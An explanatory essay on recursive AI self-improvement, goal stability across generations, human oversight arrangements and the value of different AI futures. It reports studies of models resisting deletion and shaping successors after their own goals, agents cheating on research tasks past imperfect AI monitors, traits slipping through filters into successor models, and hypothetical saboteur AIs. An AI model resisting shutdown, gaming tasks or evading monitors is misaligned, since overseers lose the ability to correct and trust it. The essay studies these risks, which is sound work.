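Byrnes starts from the fact that an AI able to run a company for years, or to found a new science, can't be choosing its actions at random. He thinks only two explanations of how it finds the right ones work in practice. The AI may be imitating people who know what to do, in which case it picks up ordinary human decency along with the skill. Or it may be a consequentialist, meaning that it has preferences about how the future turns out and searches for actions that will bring about the future it prefers. Byrnes expects a consequentialist AI to be ruthless unless its programmers find a way to prevent it.

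*Foom & Doom 2*, his longer 2025 treatment, illustrates this with a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. A sociopath who sees Ahmed learns that the queue leads to ice cream, but feels no pull to join it unless he already wants some. Most people feel some pull to fit in, because evolution gave them social instincts. Nobody yet knows how to write an equivalent into a reward function, the rule that scores an AI's actions. Crude rules fail predictably. For example, a rule meant to teach an AI that lying is bad instead teaches it to avoid getting caught.

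Byrnes accepts that current language models are mostly as nice as they seem, because they are mostly imitators. In an example he calls somewhat made up, a model's chance of producing a certain difficult proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining and 30% after reinforcement learning. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for 95% of the improvement. But he doubts that imitation can take an AI far beyond what people already know. He thinks either another kind of AI will become superintelligent or someone will give language models the full power of consequentialism, and he expects ruthlessness in both cases. A commenter objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, which makes the case for imitation less certain. By Byrnes's reasoning, that change also makes the models less safe.

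In this picture, the AI's goal is random but its ruthlessness is predictable. Byrnes is still less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. He expects programmers to write an AI's basic drives directly, whereas evolution had to shape human behaviour through drives it produced by trial and error. He also thinks a superintelligence could have lasting preferences about its own conduct and not only about outcomes, just as a person may sincerely want to be a good friend.

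The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* discusses a related claim by Yudkowsky and Soares, that training produces a tangle of alien drives that happened to score well. Carlsmith thinks pretraining counts against this. Evolution couldn't aim people at genetic fitness, since nobody had the concept until recently, but a language model learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean long before its training is over. Models have deceived people, underperformed on purpose and resisted shutdown, but mostly for goals that people can recognise, such as finishing a task or being helpful. Carlsmith had yet to see an especially worrying case of a model going rogue for a really strange goal, though he warns that this could change fast.

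Carlsmith also finds it plausible that the models' motives are quite alien underneath. His main reply is that safe motives don't have to be human-like. An image classifier may recognise cats by odd cues and still be reliable enough for real use, and an AI could similarly be safe if it followed instructions and turned down every chance to go rogue. That is a reasonable hope for AI that people still direct, but it gives little reassurance about a random foom, in which nobody gives instructions and the AI's own long-term goals determine what happens. He accepts for the sake of argument that such an AI's goals would have to be exactly right.

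Training can also produce preferences that nobody put into the data. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, taught five open-weight models different accounts of what the word "I" refers to: the model's weights, the running program, the whole family of models, its goal or its preferences. Each account was taught through 1,200 short dialogues that stated only facts, with anything that expressed a wish, a plan or a value judgement filtered out. Models that had learned "I am my weights" then rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did. They didn't become more resistant to change in general, and across all the accounts, resistance to other changes fell more often than it rose. The models chose between options in hypothetical situations, so this isn't evidence that they would resist a real deletion.

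### Whether goals survive the loop

A foom involves many rounds of improvement, so the AI may not end with the goals it got from training. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that it will keep them, and Yudkowsky has long defended this argument. Suppose a cube-making AI could rewrite itself to care about poetry. It forecasts a billion cubes if it refuses and none if it accepts. It can judge those futures only by its present goal, so it refuses. The AI doesn't need a survival instinct for this, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if a capable agent keeps pursuing it.

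The same reasoning applies to improvements. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI will fix whatever counts as a flaw by its present standards. An AI that doesn't care about people probably won't see that as a flaw. But they also think reflection could remove good goals. For example, an AI that started out with something like human curiosity might replace it with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth. By this argument, an agent with one settled goal should be stable, and an agent with many conflicting drives much less so.

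An AI might also want to keep a goal but be unable to. According to the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), mathematicians have proved conditional results about goal preservation for idealised agents, and have studied how an agent could justify trusting a successor too complex for it to simulate. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff ran into a logical difficulty with such trust in 2013. A sufficiently strong, consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that acts only on proofs has trouble approving a successor that relies on the same proofs. The survey treats it as an open question whether safeguards in systems based on language models would last through long chains of updates.

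There is little experimental evidence on long chains. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that every model tested became less safe after training on data it had generated, and that the damage grew as self-training continued. *SEABench* (2026) argues that the study compared agents before and after they evolved without tracing particular failures to self-evolution, so chance or other factors could account for some of them. The criticism is fair, although chance alone is unlikely to explain a decline in every model.

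Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed one harmless trait through ten generations of models. They trained a copy of a small language model to prefer owls, then had it continue 30,000 sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained words and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers. That copy wrote the numbers for the next one, and so on. When asked to choose an animal, the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, while the copy trained to prefer owls mentioned them every time. The next model mentioned them in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth-generation models in 21.1%. After the first step, the rate fell by about a tenth per generation.

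The trait could also persist without showing in what the models wrote. When the researchers removed the standard instructions before each conversation, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the direction of the owl-trained models. The experiment used only three chains, two of them picked because an unusually large share of their data passed the filter, and a liking for owls is very different from a final goal. Still, the result fits neither perfect preservation nor rapid loss. Vo and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by another group, in which seven traits mostly faded or held steady over repeated rounds of training. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse.

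Slow drift is easy to miss if developers compare each model only with the one before. If each round changed 1% of a model's value judgements and no later round changed them back, each model would closely match the one before, but only 37% of the original judgements would be left after a hundred rounds. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed set of safeguards for self-improving models, therefore measures drift against the first model in the chain.

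A system can also change goals on purpose. Ord warns that one unaligned AI could corrupt all its successors. If each of twenty generations had an independent 2% chance of producing such a saboteur, the chance of at least one would be 33%. Drift might weaken a bad goal as easily as a good one, but a saboteur would try to preserve its own goal. The owl experiment hints at how that could happen, since a trait got through a filter that blocked all words. Hao and Ho also let their models control the design of a successor. The original models chose to have it follow the human operator 96% of the time. Models that identified with their model family, their goal or their preferences made it a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of cases.

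Goals might drift early in a foom, until some system learned to keep them fixed. The final goals would then be whatever that system happened to have at the time. Yudkowsky and Soares note that today's AIs understand their own weights no better than people understand their own neurons, and they expect that to change.

### An AI with reason to stop

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that an AI that can't pass on its goals would see improving itself as a bad idea. For example, an AI rewarded in training for making paperclips might come to value bending wire, because that is how it makes them. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting metal is faster and comes to value casting. The successor is better in every way by the standard of the reward, but to the first AI it is a powerful rival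 for the world's metal. Copying the reward function didn't pass on the goal the first AI had learned, because that goal is spread across billions of numbers that the AI can't read.

The outcome depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor. Salib thinks AI will most likely see the risk first, then become able to improve itself, and only then solve alignment, because most people can grasp the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that AI will plateau at roughly human level, at least if the AIs have any say in it. The most dangerous orders are those in which AI solves alignment early, but that would be likely only if alignment were easy, in which case people would probably solve it too.

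The argument is a problem for the assumption that every capable AI will rush to improve itself, but it's weaker as a forecast. People decide when to train the next model, and Salib allows that they could push past the plateau themselves. An AI that cares only about its current task loses nothing if its successor has other goals, and the original models in Hao and Ho's experiment showed little sign of the fear that Salib describes. Even an AI with long-term goals might risk building a successor because, as Salib notes, companies are likely to stop running old models when better ones arrive. If the AI had a 30% chance of passing its goals to its own successor, and a 5% chance that the company's next model would share them, it would do better to build the successor.

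If the successor's values did change, the AI couldn't undo it. In a shorter version of the paper, Salib points out that the successor wouldn't want to change back, since it would be protecting its new goals. If he is broadly right, the fooms most prone to drift would be those that people push forward before anyone can align a successor, because an AI that understood the risk would wait.

### Trained on human writing, then left alone

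Suppose a company trains a model on human writing, and the model then improves itself on unattended computers until it is superintelligent. Nobody chose its final goals, and nobody can change them now. But its first concepts and habits all came from people, including many who never thought about AI, and some of what it absorbed will have been cruel or foolish. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that models trained on writing about AI tend to become aligned or misaligned as that writing describes, so even stories about AI may have affected how this one behaves.

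The requirement that humans have no influence over a random foom's final goals is ambiguous in this case. If any trace of people counted as influence, no AI built on Earth could start a random foom, because people write the training programs too. The term is more useful if influence means the ability to steer those goals. By that standard this foom is random, although its final goals may still be partly human.

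In the comments on his 2026 essay, Byrnes and a commenter disagree about how human language models would stay if they developed on their own for a long time. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of them in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to find that they have invented new sciences. He thinks errors would have piled up if the models had kept whatever ideas seemed right, so something in the box must have selected ideas by their results. Over the centuries, that selection would have diluted the influence of human writing to nothing. The commenter replied that people also invent things by pursuing results, yet their social instincts keep them from being ruthless, so models that had picked up those instincts might keep them too. Byrnes doubts this because he thinks language models imitate what people know at a given moment, not how people change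 as they learn.

A thought experiment makes the disagreement more precise: a second copy of the same system is trained on the library of the birds who care about prime numbers of stones, then left alone for just as long. If both systems end up with the same goals, the writing made no difference, and the foom was random in content as well as in control. If the second system still cares about stones, something of the first one's human library has probably lasted too. In the owl experiment, a very small version of this test, the difference in training was still visible after ten generations. But every generation started again from the same original model, and the models weren't selected for getting results, which is the pressure that Byrnes expects to remove the human influence.

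## What it could mean for humans to be alongside

People mean different things by "humans alongside", but they usually mean more than a system that learns from human writing and then improves itself unattended. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause a catastrophe, says that any description of a self-improvement loop should specify how much people do in it, and where. At least five arrangements are worth distinguishing.

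| Arrangement | What people influence | What happens as the foom speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| People set the goals, then step back | Everything the AI aims at, but only once | Little, if the goals are right and last |
| People approve each step | Which changes go ahead | Reviewers hold up the loop or approve what they don't understand |
| People and AI do the research together | Directions and methods | The human part limits the pace until someone removes it |
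| People enhance their minds or become software | Whatever they can keep up with | Biological enhancement soon falls behind, but software people might not |
| People only live on within the result | Their own lives, at most | Little, because they were not steering |

A single project could pass through several of these, for example starting with joint research and ending with goals that people set and then left alone.

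### Setting the goals and stepping back

The clearest proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's (2004) suggestion that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had developed further together.

His example is Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has followed his instruction without helping him. It takes only a small extrapolation to see that Fred would want box B, and he would agree at once. Working out what he would want after years of learning and argument takes a much larger one, and the present Fred might not recognise the result.

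Yudkowsky named three things that make an extrapolation of a person's later wishes less trustworthy. The wishes might be unpredictable ("spread"), contradict each other ("muddle"), or be too far from the person's present thinking for them to understand ("distance"). He therefore thought the AI should need much stronger grounds for acting on people's behalf than for holding back. If wiser versions of ourselves would be horrified by a plan, that is a good reason to drop it even if we can't follow their reasoning, but their liking a plan for reasons nobody alive can grasp is a poor reason to carry it out. Later in the same essay, he was less sure that this rule belonged in the first version of the system.

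"Coherent" means that the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, gives the example that the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want to avoid that, but shouldn't intervene over pizza toppings, because people might never agree on them. A few people who care strongly could outweigh many who care slightly, so this isn't quite a majority vote.

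Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) specifies a way to find out what people would want, rather than a list of good values, because people today are probably wrong about something. Arbital illustrates the problem by imagining that the ancient Greeks had programmed a superintelligence and asked it for glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky called CEV an "initial dynamic", which would first work out what arrangement humanity would choose. That arrangement might not be CEV, and if people would prefer that no such system ran at all, it should shut itself down.

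Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), people's wishes continue to have enormous influence long after the launch, but the AI acts on its own model of those wishes and never has to ask anyone. If the model is good, the rules change before people think to complain, but if it is bad, people may have no way to correct it.

Arbital considers CEV far too hard for a first attempt at superintelligence, partly because even "know more" is difficult to define. It recommends starting with an AI that performs a limited task, and says people could agree in advance to attempt CEV next. It also treats whether to let anyone check the result as a hard question. A check could catch a disastrous mistake, but it would also tempt the checker to replace humanity's wishes with their own. One suggested compromise is to let a single person see the result and reply only "proceed" or "stop", perhaps in a room with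 explosives that go off if the reply is "stop", so that nothing else gets out.

Someone also has to decide whose wishes count. Arbital proposes all living humans, as a simple boundary that most people could accept. It adds a yes-or-no check, based on the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors, in case most of humanity would be willing to enslave artificial minds. A commenter objects that equal weights are an odd way to avoid conflict, because they would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators involved. The objection seems right, and it means people would have to negotiate a political settlement before the launch.

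Once the AI is running, its speed does this arrangement little harm, because nobody has to keep up. The harm comes from rushing the work beforehand. Yudkowsky expected programmers to spend years on the initial dynamic, and a laboratory three months ahead of its rival doesn't have that long. The arrangement also fails completely if the AI's goals don't survive the rounds of improvement, and people who have stepped back might not find out until it is too late.

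### Approving each step

*HLER* (2026) describes a mostly automated system for economic research with "human decision gates". A researcher chooses among the hypotheses, evaluates intermediate results and decides whether a draft paper needs more work. A laboratory could put similar gates into a self-improvement loop, so that a person must approve each model before it helps build the next. This would give people a veto in every round, which would be very useful as long as they can recognise a bad step.

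How much human review slows self-improvement depends on how long each review takes. If each takes two weeks and everything else takes no time, a year allows at most 26 rounds. If each round improves capability by 20%, the total gain is 1.2²⁶, or about 114-fold. One-day reviews would in theory allow 365 rounds and a gain of about 10²⁹, but experiments, chips or energy would limit progress long before that. Even so, halving the review time to one week would allow 52 rounds and square the year's gain, to about 13,000-fold, so a laboratory in a race would have a strong reason to hurry its reviewers.

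The laboratory could also let the AI keep improving itself during the review. At 20% a day, the version reviewed each fortnight would be about thirteen times as capable as the one before it. The laboratory could truthfully report that people had approved every version it released, but the reviewers would be judging a much bigger change each time, and a rejection would throw away two weeks of work.

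Reviewers may also have a lot to read. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collects 169 records of AI agents cheating on machine-learning research tasks, for instance by training on the test data. In 128 of these, the researchers had inserted the cheating into an honest record, so they knew exactly where it was. The median record contained over a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which was a cheat. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about twelve hours to read it.

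AI monitors read much faster than people, but they miss things. Li and colleagues tested eight models, and the best scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of cheating commands a monitor flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Anthropic already has Claude review every proposed change to its code, and estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. These reviews are useful, but people who rely on them are approving changes partly based on another AI's judgment.

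Human approval at each step stops working once new versions arrive faster than reviewers can understand them, which happens at a fairly modest speed. After that, either self-improvement pauses while reviewers catch up, or reviewers approve versions they don't understand. The second outcome is more dangerous because it looks just like control from the outside.

### Doing the research together

People who share the work can influence what gets built, as well as refuse to build it. Weston and Foerster (2025), both researchers at Meta, base their proposal for "co-improvement" on this in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They want laboratories to train AI to work with human researchers, from finding problems to designing experiments and analysing errors. Laboratories made AI better at coding by building coding tests and training data, and Weston and Foerster expect the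 same effort to make AI a better colleague. They also expect people to understand more as the AI improves, so that both end up far more capable than people are now, which they call "co-superintelligence".

They think this would be faster than leaving AI to improve itself, because AI isn't yet mature enough to do so and people and AI are good at different things. Human researchers took many wrong turns before reaching past breakthroughs, such as the combination of the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures and the AlexNet neural network. AI help should bring the next one sooner. They also think co-improvement would be safer, because people involved at every step would have more chances to steer. An AI told to "solve AI" on its own might settle on a solution that ignores human needs.

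Over time, the two reasons stop supporting the same conclusion. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects, and a successful project to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. Yet they want people to remain a necessary part of every kind of decision. Their argument about speed explains why people should take part while they still add something, but not what would keep them necessary after that.

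People can limit the pace even while they contribute. If they must do 5% of the original work at human speed, Amdahl's law caps the overall speed-up at twentyfold. When AI does the rest *s* times faster, the work takes 0.05 + 0.95/*s* of its original time. The overall speed-up is 6.9 times when *s* = 10, 16.8 times when *s* = 100, and 19.6 times when *s* = 1,000.

Once AI is a hundred times faster at its part, any further increase in its speed would make the laboratory's overall progress less than a fifth faster. A laboratory in a hurry would therefore try to cut the human part, since reducing it from 5% to 1% would raise the maximum overall speed-up from 20 times to 100. More staff could help if the human work can be divided among them, but not if each judgement depends on the one before. Keeping people in the loop doesn't by itself prevent a foom, because a twentyfold speed-up would still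 fit twenty years of progress into one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that fully autonomous loops could bring the most dramatic growth.

Results from 2026 cast doubt on several of Weston and Foerster's premises, including that AI had not yet solved coding. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged success. In July, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information that for most tasks he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human research intern.

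Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak model's performance alone, and 100% matched the strong model's performance when it learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 combined hours of work, for about $18,000. Their result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which matters a great deal but is a small part of the labour.

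*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) more directly challenges the claim that people and AI are faster together. The team had built several generations of tools that kept its members closely involved in directing the research, pointing the agents to the literature and checking each result before the work moved on. Most of this made the agents stop and wait, and when the researchers withdrew, the agents became "far more productive". This is the team's judgement of its own project, but it is what one would expect if waiting for people was the bottleneck.

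Li and colleagues, including Weston as a senior author, found that people still helped a lot with a different kind of work. They had an AI agent design benchmarks for AI researchers, which needed to be both valid and hard. When the agent chose its own subject, the same model scored 90 out of 100 on the resulting benchmark, which was too easy to be much use. When a one-sentence instruction told the agent to test whether AI can judge authors' replies to criticisms of their papers, the score was 84. With a detailed specification and hand-picked source material, it fell to 43.5. In another trial, the agent stopped making progress on a benchmark about faulty training code, and the researchers split the run in two. The branch that received three pieces of human advice got the score down to 64, while the other got it down only to 88.

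This is decent evidence that human direction helps, though it comes from very few runs. The unaided agent also worked on a different subject, and the detailed instructions came with source material, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from human judgement. Li and colleagues expect the pattern to change as models improve.

The two studies are compatible, because the people who slowed their agents down supervised constantly, whereas the people who helped gave a few specific instructions at the start or when the agent was stuck. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions is consistent with this. Mythos Preview's 64% success rate against humans came from moments when the human had taken a wrong turn. At 127 other moments, when the human's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. People and AI still seem to have complementary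 skills, but the human contribution is shrinking towards a small amount of very good direction. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI still describes people as "central to AI development".

### When people start to slow the work down

Working together is faster only while people speed up the work more than they slow it down. In April 2026, Ajeya Cotra set out milestones on the blog Planned Obsolescence toward the point where this stops being true. She asks how much output a field would lose if all the people in it stopped working. In farming, the answer is still 100%, because the tractors would sit idle. Farming would also lose well over 90% of its output without machines. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

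The table shows her three milestones with invented figures for a laboratory that produces 100 units of research when people and AI work together.

| Milestone | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 50 |
| Adequacy: AI can barely keep going alone | 2 | 30 |
| Parity: losing the AI hurts more than losing the people | 20 | 19 |
| Supremacy: removing the people raises output | 101 | 1 |

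At parity in this example, removing the people would still reduce the laboratory's output by 80%. Cotra had earlier used "full automation" to mean a loss of 25% or less, which lies between parity and supremacy. Chess is well past supremacy. For the same money, computers playing alone would easily beat teams of people and computers, and a human on such a team could draw only by letting the computer choose every move.

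Cotra thought AI research would reach adequacy within a couple of years, and she wouldn't have been shocked if it already had. This would be hard to notice, because no laboratory would hand its research to an AI that could barely do it. She guessed that parity might take another couple of years. Millions of AIs would then be working on better AI, which could bring supremacy within another year. On those guesses, people would start to slow AI research down by about 2031. She made them before METR's autumn report on the faster pace at Anthropic.

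Cotra applies the same milestones to AI production, which includes chip factories, power stations and everything else that AI runs on. AI would reach these later than the research milestones because they require robots and many physical skills. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI could sustain itself and keep growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never happen. If Lee is right, people would still have some bargaining power long after they were no longer needed for AI research, because they could stop supplying chips and electricity. But that would be a crude way to influence an AI's goals.

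The chess comparison leaves out that people who build AI can disagree about what they should be building, whereas everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess. Cotra measures technical progress on benchmarks, but a researcher who slows that progress might be the one who notices that a benchmark rewards the wrong thing. Li and colleagues similarly write that nobody yet knows how to delegate the judgement of which problems are worth solving. People could therefore still be valuable after supremacy, but keeping them would slow progress. Joint research would then continue only if laboratories accepted the slower pace or rules required them to.

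### Enhanced people and uploads

If people are the slow part of the loop, one response is to make them smarter. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on the dangers of human intelligence amplification (HIA), describes strong amplification as a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points. That would take an average person to genius level, or a genius to world class.

Yudkowsky and Soares think enhancing humans can't keep them level with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, another supplement to their book, they compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to compete with Ford's Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but engineers could not have built one before the car or around the same time, even with a twenty-year head start.

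They are no more hopeful about connecting brains to computers. A screen already delivers information about as fast as a person can read. To do much better, a device would have to fit new knowledge into someone's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from understanding how brains store those. Even if the device worked, an AI might do the same thing ten thousand times faster.

Each round of genetic enhancement takes especially long because a child needs about 25 years to become a researcher. If AI capability doubled only once a year, it would increase more than 33-million-fold in that time.

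Yudkowsky and Soares support enhancement anyway, because they think smarter people might solve alignment. They write in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that humans come "pre-aligned", meaning that even the cleverest people have roughly the same social motives as everyone else. They think today's alignment researchers can't tell when they have a real solution, just as alchemists sincerely believed they were close to making gold. They hope that researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves. These researchers would need to learn how to build a superintelligence with the right goals, but they wouldn't need to become superintelligent themselves.

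Human enhancement would take years or decades. Yudkowsky and Soares insist that it can't happen alongside a race to build AI, so they want the AI companies shut down first. They therefore defend enhancement as preparation for choosing an AI's goals well, and don't expect enhanced people to keep up during a foom. They also accept that a group of enhanced researchers might try to seize power. They would reduce that risk by enhancing people slowly, choosing visibly altruistic people and carefully designing the institution around them.

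In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, the blogger tsvibt (2025) argues that enhancing human intelligence would reduce the risk of human extinction. Making people less intelligent surely wouldn't reduce that risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence happened to be the best one, so more intelligence would probably help. This is a good reply to the view that enhancement is useless, but it doesn't show that enhancement would arrive in time, and some of the smarter people might use their abilities to build dangerous AI sooner.

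The best argument that people could stay involved is that they may not need to match the AI at everything if they can understand its work well enough to judge it. A participant in a forum discussion, *why not to solve alignment by making superintelligent humans*, adds that an aligned superintelligence probably takes more intelligence to build than "a random superintelligence". If so, extra human intelligence is most useful to people trying to choose the AI's goals, since those who don't try can build a superintelligence without it.

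Biology may also be less of a limit than it looks. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* discusses "Algernon's law", which holds that any change evolution could have made to the brain but didn't would probably have harmed reproduction or done nothing for it. The essay describes several ways around this, such as selecting for intelligence more strongly than evolution did or using resources that evolution lacked. For example, a brain that needed far more food might have starved its owner in the Stone Age but would be no great burden now.

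Uploading would go much further. An upload is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person would. Unlike a living brain, it could run on faster hardware and make copies of itself. The engineers in Yudkowsky's 2008 thought experiment, who ran as software on the chips they designed, were effectively uploads.

An upload running a hundred times as fast as a brain could finish a two-week review in under three and a half hours. If uploads did the 5% of the research done by humans, the maximum speedup would rise from 20 times to 2,000 times. Uploads would also start out with the values of real people, which no known method of training an AI can guarantee. If they then improved their own minds, humans themselves would be undergoing foom, which is about the strongest version of "humans alongside" possible.

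But nobody has ever uploaded a person, and uploading would have to work before AI got too far ahead, which was also the problem with the cyborg horses. Yudkowsky and Soares also worry that if scientists began to work out how brains store thoughts, AI researchers would use the half-finished results first. That worry seems at least as serious for uploading, which needs a working copy of the whole brain. Uploads that edited themselves might drift from their original values, and a person who could run ten thousand copies of themselves would have a great deal of power over everyone else. The case for uploads is therefore stronger if the world stops or greatly slows AI development than if there is a race.

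### Living on within the result

People might also survive a foom they did not steer. An AI with goals of its own would run the world, and people would keep their homes, their property or perhaps a planet. However fast the AI improved, speed alone would not end this arrangement, because people would not be trying to keep up. It would last as long as the AI had a reason to allow it.

Humans could end up alongside an AI even after a random foom. An AI whose goals nobody chose might care about people slightly, or might leave them alone because removing them wasn't worth the trouble. Daily life could then look much as it would if people had chosen the AI's goals well, until people wanted something changed. They could expect a response if the AI's goals gave weight to their wishes, but otherwise they might get one only when it served the AI's goals, however comfortable they were. The presence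 of people after a foom is therefore poor evidence that they influenced the outcome.

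## The argument that a random foom would be worse

People might live comfortably after a foom whose goals nobody chose, so anyone arguing against random fooms has to explain what else would go wrong. The usual argument has five premises.

1. The winner of a foom controls vast resources.
2. What the winner does with them depends on its goals.
3. A good future needs many specific goals to be right at once.
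4. Processes that nobody directs rarely produce those goals.
5. Human influence makes them likelier.

The first four claims imply that a random foom would probably go badly. The fifth is needed to conclude that it would be worse than a foom with humans alongside. Yudkowsky argued for much of this in 2009, and in 2022 Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, who worked at his institute, turned it into a comparison between four futures. Soares made the judgements in it, and Bensinger devised many of the categories.

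### Four futures

In the first future, humans build a superintelligence and solve every problem in aiming it at what they would ideally want. In the second, humans never get advanced AI or greatly enhanced minds. Soares finds this so implausible that he imagines our world as a simulation whose operator keeps stopping us. In the third, a random alien species that solved its own alignment problem arrives tomorrow and uses everything within reach for its own goals. In the fourth, humans build a superintelligence that isn't aimed at what they would ideally want.

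Soares ranks the futures in that order and expects a large drop in value at each step. He is least sure of the step from unaided humans to aliens, which he calls plausible but much harder to predict.

The first future is a foom with humans alongside in which people set the goals, and the fourth is close to a random foom. The middle two help separate the value of intelligence from the value of human goals, because unaided humans have roughly the right goals but little power to achieve them, while the aliens have enormous power but goals of their own.

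Bensinger asked Soares to sort the possible outcomes into seven bins. The last column of the table gives Soares's guesses for unaided humans, assuming that no aliens or alien AI ever interfere with them.

| Outcome | What it means | Unaided humans, left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilisations | 68% |
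| Pretty Good | At least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, with plenty of conscious experience | 7% |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | under 0.5% |

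Soares warns that his numbers are rough, unstable and off the cuff, and that they don't come from a quantitative model. He gives them because words like "likely" would be even less informative.

The table's figures for unaided humans leave out the risk from aliens. Soares gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens eventually overpower these humans, a 30% chance that an AI that aliens built and lost control of does, and a 20% chance that the humans keep their part of the universe. Multiplying the table's figures by 20% gives unaided humans about a 3% chance of reaching a strong utopia under their own control and a 14% chance of a weak one.

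Soares expects aliens because of a timing argument that owes a lot to Robin Hanson. If intelligent life is common, some species will spread out and take the resources, so any newcomer has to appear early or not at all, whereas if it is extremely rare, humans could have appeared at almost any point in the universe's history. Humans seem to be early, perhaps within a billion years of when life first became possible. But intelligence might have evolved at least 100 million years earlier than it did, in the age of the dinosaurs, and nobody has taken the Earth in the meantime. Soares concludes that aliens probably exist and that the nearest are more than 100 million light years away, though he rates the evidence as weak to moderate.

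He expects humans with a fully aligned superintelligence to do superbly, almost by definition, and most alien futures to be pretty good or "meh". He expects misaligned AI to kill everyone and turn the reachable universe into something like tiny molecular squiggles, which would be an Unconscious Meh.

### Worse by what standard

Soares judges every future by cosmopolitan value, a standard of good that embraces strange minds and ways of life and doesn't favour humans as such. By "worse" he therefore doesn't just mean "less human", which would make the argument trivial. He thinks the best possible future would probably look unrecognisably alien. He wants people to build new kinds of minds and befriend them, and he hopes their descendants will have values that would baffle him. He would prefer a universe that humans shared with worthwhile aliens to one they had to themselves, even though sharing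 would leave humans with fewer stars.

In one of Soares's examples, humans trade with a species of ant-people who would gladly kill them and lay eggs in their corpses. The ant-people keep the peace only because humans are well defended. Soares would still wish them well. But if they were about to wipe out a gentler species, the Fuzzies, he would bargain for the Fuzzies' lives. He would not agree to care less about the Fuzzies as a compromise with the ant-people, who don't care about the Fuzzies at all.

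Soares argues that a cosmopolitan can prefer human goals to alien ones without being parochial. Cosmopolitanism can't mean giving equal weight to every possible goal, he says, because then a cosmopolitan would be as pleased with a galaxy of paperclips as with a galaxy of friendly, varied, feeling creatures. Anyone who prefers the second galaxy is using a standard, which has to exist in somebody's mind. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2009. The wish to welcome many kinds of mind is itself one that some humans happen to have, and a machine that maximises paperclips lacks it.

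This is a good answer to the charge of favouring humans as such, but it still gives humans an advantage, because people are more likely than anyone else to satisfy a standard that people came up with. An alien species might rank the four futures differently by its own standard. Humans can still fail by theirs, though, and a human empire that enslaved billions of digital minds would rank below a kindly alien civilisation. Someone who believes in an objective morality that any intelligent being would discover can reject this way of judging, but Soares thinks no such standard is "written in the stars", and that humans would have no reason to obey one if it were.

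### Power and goals

The claim that a foom's winner controls vast resources depends partly on astronomy. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) estimates that a civilisation starting from Earth could affect 20 billion galaxies, and suggests that the first period of settlement could decide who owns nearly all of them. Soares thinks the region at stake is smaller, because aliens will claim the rest, but that it is still a sphere of stars about 250 million light years in radius.

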